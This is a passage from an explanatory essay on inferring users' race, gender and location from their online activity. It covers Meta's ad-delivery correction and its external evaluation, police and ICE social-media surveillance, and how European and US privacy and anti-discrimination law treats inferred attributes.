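To correct a racial imbalance in who sees an ad, Meta first has to guess users' race from their surname and postal code, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Errors in these guesses can hide part of the imbalance. Suppose an audience is half Black and half white, and the method labels 80% of each group correctly. If two thirds of the views go to white users, the method will count only 60% as theirs. The measured variance from the audience's 50% is then 10%, which meets the target, but the real variance is 17%.

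Imana and colleagues tested the system by running the same advertisements with and without it, on subjects that tend to produce a skew, such as hair products and golf. They switched the system on by declaring an advertisement as housing. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. However, the researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the advertisements that had run with the system on. Those advertisements were therefore bound to come out close to that estimate. The experiment shows that the system makes delivery more uniform, but it is weaker evidence that the system reaches the right mix.

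When Meta's system for making delivery more uniform was on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups in the comparison saw the advertisement less. Meta could also meet the settlement's targets without reaching more people, because the targets are based on total views. For example, an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would have no variance by gender.

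The targets also give every advertisement equal weight, regardless of its size. Using data on political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% of campaigns would exempt 79% of all views. They show that the settlement would allow such an exemption, but not that Meta makes one.

Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, but this version was much weaker than the court-supervised one for housing. When the researchers declared the hair product advertisement as a housing advertisement, Black users made up 43% to 44% of its audience. When they declared the same advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, the share was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without any correction.

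Court oversight of the housing system was due to end on 27 June 2026. In May 2026, *Into the Unknown* (2026) still described the system as handling housing, credit and job advertisements on Meta's platforms. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but the settlement's schedule has run out, and the weak correction for jobs and credit is a reason to keep testing the housing system.

In Europe, equality bodies have ruled against Meta over job advertisements. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, as Dotto (2025) reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The Institute relied on experiments by the campaign group Global Witness. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025,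 which Meta rejected, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither body can impose a fine. When Global Witness and others filed the complaints, a Meta spokesperson pointed to the company's restrictions on what employers can target, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*, but those restrictions cannot prevent the algorithm from skewing who sees an ad that the employer has aimed at everyone.

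### Geofeedia and the police, 2016

Geofeedia, a Chicago company, sold software for searching public posts by place and topic. *Facebook, Instagram, and Twitter Provided Data Access for a Surveillance Product* (Cagle, 2016) describes what the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California learned about Geofeedia from police records. Instagram gave the company a stream of public posts, including any location tags. Facebook gave it a feed of public posts that mentioned a chosen topic, such as a hashtag, event or place. Twitter, through a subsidiary, gave it searchable access to public tweets.

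Geofeedia claimed 500 clients in law enforcement and public safety. In an email to police, it boasted of covering the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, over the police killing of Michael Brown. Police in Oakland and Baltimore used its software to monitor protests. The ACLU asked 63 Californian agencies for records. Of the 52 that had replied, 21 used tools for monitoring social media and 13 of those used Geofeedia, according to The Washington Times (2016). Facebook and Instagram cut off the company's access in September 2016, and Twitter did so on 11 October, the day the ACLU published its findings.

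Police did monitor social-media users, partly through the topics they posted about. Geofeedia claimed in a promotional case study that Baltimore police ran photographs from social media through facial recognition and arrested people who had outstanding warrants. If this is true, the harm came from photographs and location tags. Cagle describes no case in which police worked out where an activist lived from the mix of her topics, which is the attack that Zakhary and colleagues designed their program to stop.

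### Immigration enforcement, 2025 and 2026

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) runs the largest documented programmes of recent years. In September 2025 it paid $2 million for two tools from Penlink, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026). One, Tangles, analyses the sentiment of posts, tries to identify faces and puts accounts on a watch list. The other, Webloc, shows which phones were in a given place at a given time and where else they have been, so ICE has little reason to estimate anyone's location from hashtags. ICE can search both tools without a warrant.

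ICE also spent $5.7 million on software from Zignal Labs, which processes more than 8 billion posts a day in over 100 languages, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICE launches AI-powered surveillance system to monitor millions online*. The daily post count measures the product's capacity, not how many people ICE has investigated with it.

People also review posts. NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists* describes a proposal for 12 contractors in Vermont and 16 in California to search Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X for leads and combine what they found with property records, phone bills and vehicle registrations. ICE was still gauging contractors' interest then. According to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), ICE asked contractors to watch nine platforms in real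 time and log criticism every day, and by December 2026 it had hired the company Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million.

In October 2025 the US State Department announced that it had revoked the visas of at least six foreigners over their comments on the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The revocations were based on what they openly wrote, and no classifier had to guess their ethnicity or home. Inference could help officials act against posts by anonymous accounts, because they would first have to find out who wrote a post and whether that person is a foreigner.

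Monitoring may also affect people who are not investigated, if they stop posting to be safe. In autumn 2025, three labour unions sued over the government's monitoring of noncitizens' posts. In October 2026, a federal court refused to dismiss the case (Femia, 2026, *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*), but it did not decide whether the monitoring is lawful. Femia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, represents the unions.

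### Treatment based on a wrong guess

Most wrong labels probably have no effect that the person would notice. The advertising executive whom data brokers had listed as a Southeast Asian single mother found the label absurd, but The Record did not report any harm to her. The surveys of X users counted wrong gender labels but did not measure any resulting harm.

Misreading a post can do much more harm when the police act on it. In October 2017 Haaretz reported that Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian building worker over a photograph he had posted of himself beside a bulldozer. He had captioned it "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook's automatic translation turned into "attack them" in Hebrew. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police released him after several hours, and Facebook apologised. This was a translation error, not a wrongly inferred attribute,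 but the officers made the same mistake as an attacker who treats a classifier's guess as fact.

Such mistakes make up a larger share of a classifier's flags when the group is rare. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 accounts for a trait that one user in a thousand has, using a classifier that is right for 95% of users with the trait and 95% of those without it. It will flag 95 of the 100 users who have the trait and 4,995 who don't, so fewer than 2% of the flags will be correct. An advertiser could ignore these errors, but an official who questions the flagged users or refuses them visas would harm thousands of people who don't have the trait.

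The errors also fall more heavily on some groups than on others, as the tests on gender and ethnicity showed.

### European law on inferred attributes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives extra protection to "special categories" of data. These include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or location. A company needs an additional justification to use such data, most often the person's explicit consent.

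For years it was unclear whether the extra protection covered a trait that had only been inferred. The EU Court of Justice addressed this on 1 August 2022 in case C-184/20. The head of a publicly funded body in Lithuania had refused to file a declaration of interests, part of which the country's ethics commission would have published online, including the name of his spouse or partner. The declaration would not state his sexual orientation, but a reader could infer it from the name. The Court ruled that publishing such data amounts to processing a special category of personal data.

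In a July 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court added that the protection applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company did not mean to obtain it. An ethnic label from a hashtag classifier would therefore fall under the special rules even when it is wrong.

An attacker might rely on the GDPR's exception for data that people have "manifestly made public". It is doubtful that a public post about Lunar New Year makes the user's ethnicity public if the attacker has to infer it. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, so it may not cover someone who profiles a neighbour out of curiosity.

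In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. A leaked draft would have limited the extra protection to data that reveal a trait directly, which would have reversed much of the 2022 ruling. The Commission left this limit out of the published proposal.

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data. Unlike the GDPR, it makes no exception for consent. It has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to all but the smallest since February 2024. Platforms may still target advertisements at adults by inferred gender or location, but a separate article bans all advertising based on profiling to users they know to be minors.

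The article has had some effect. In June 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by the groups they had joined, after civil-society organisations complained that groups could reveal special categories of personal data and the Commission asked for information. Bouchaud's examples of political and religious keywords on X date from after the ban took effect, and several organisations based a complaint on them in July 2025. The Commission fined X €120 million that December for its paid checkmarks, its advertising archive and its refusal to give data to researchers, not for targeting.

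The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025, is stricter. Anyone who targets online political advertisements with personal data must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained that person's explicit, separate consent to this use. Profiling with special categories of personal data is forbidden even with consent. Google and Meta responded by ceasing to sell political advertisements in the EU. Meta, which called the requirements unworkable, also stopped selling advertisements on social issues there. These withdrawals ended the microtargeting of paid political advertisements on those services, but also prevented small parties and charities from buying untargeted ones.

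(The EU's AI Act bans software that infers race or political opinions from biometric data, such as faces. Text and hashtags are not biometric data, so the ban does not cover them.)

### American law on inferred attributes

Congress had passed no general privacy law by the end of 2025, so the rules in the United States vary by state and by how the data is used. California's privacy law counts inferences about a person as personal information if a business uses them to create a profile. It exempts much publicly available information, but in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that an inference is not exempt merely because a business drew it from public facts. A Californian can therefore ask a large company what it has inferred about her. Colorado's rules explicitly cover sensitive inferences, such as those about ethnicity, and generally require consent to process them. Maryland's law,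 in effect since October 2025, bans the sale of sensitive data outright.

The treatment of an attribute can differ widely from one law to another:

| Law | Ethnicity | Gender | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Special category, even when inferred | Ordinary personal data | Ordinary personal data |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26(3) | No profiling for advertisements | Allowed for adults | Allowed for adults |
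| EU political advertising regulation | No profiling for targeting | Only with separate consent | Only with separate consent |
| US Fair Housing Act, for housing | Discrimination forbidden | Discrimination forbidden | Not protected in itself |
| California privacy law | Sensitive | Ordinary personal information | Sensitive only if precise |

Anti-discrimination law can apply to the delivery of advertisements as well as their targeting. In 2023 a California appeal court allowed a woman to sue Facebook under the state's civil rights law, alleging that it had not shown her insurance advertisements because of her age and gender. Facebook argued that federal law protects platforms from liability for other people's content, but the court held that this protection did not cover Facebook's own tools for selecting an audience.

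In its 2022 lawsuit against Meta, the federal government argued both that Meta intentionally classified users by protected characteristics and that its software affected groups unequally, whatever the intention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law on unequal effects. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but it is harder to prove when software never receives a user's race and relies on behaviour that correlates with it.

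The Federal Trade Commission has also acted against unfair inferences. In December 2024 it accused the data broker Mobilewalla of collecting and selling sensitive location data without consent. The company had used phone data to analyse the racial make-up of crowds that protested after the killing of George Floyd in 2020. The resulting order restricted the company's use of data from sensitive places, but neither it nor the other measures would stop a person from guessing users' traits by reading a hashtag page.

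### If the posts are public

Defenders of attribute inference often argue that it takes nothing from anybody, because the user chose to publish, any reader could draw the same conclusion, and people have always guessed at each other's backgrounds. A similar argument, taken further, appears in an ICE document. *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that the document says users can opt out of monitoring by not posting.

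The defence is persuasive for many uses. Someone who sees an advertisement for hiking boots after posting about the Alps has lost little or nothing. Inference from public posts can also serve the public, as when researchers suspected that the Iranian government was running accounts that posed as Scottish.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that moving it to another setting can violate those norms even if the information was never secret. For example, a woman who posts about a protest expects other protesters and some opponents to read her post, but she doesn't expect it to put her on a list of likely Black tenants sent to her landlord.

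The other reply is that a hundred posts may together reveal a user's home city even though each reveals almost nothing, and the user never chose to disclose it. The US Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in 1989, when it refused to let reporters obtain a person's criminal record from the FBI. Every entry was public in some courthouse, but the Court saw a vast difference between scattered files and a computerised summary. The effort of compiling information protected people then, but GPT-4 removed most of that protection because it could process a profile for four cents.

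The two replies show that agreeing to have one's posts read is different from agreeing to be profiled, though they don't prove that every inference is harmful. The difference matters most when the profiler can refuse someone a home, a job or a visa. Advising people not to post is also a poor remedy if the harm is that they stop speaking.

Privacy cannot solve the problem with the job advertisements. Meta's correction system takes gender from what users report about themselves, so many of the women who never saw the lumber jobs had probably told Facebook that they were women. Hiding their gender from a classifier would not necessarily have helped, because the software could still have predicted from their behaviour that they were unlikely to click. They also had no way to complain, because nobody can see which advertisements Facebook shows to other people.
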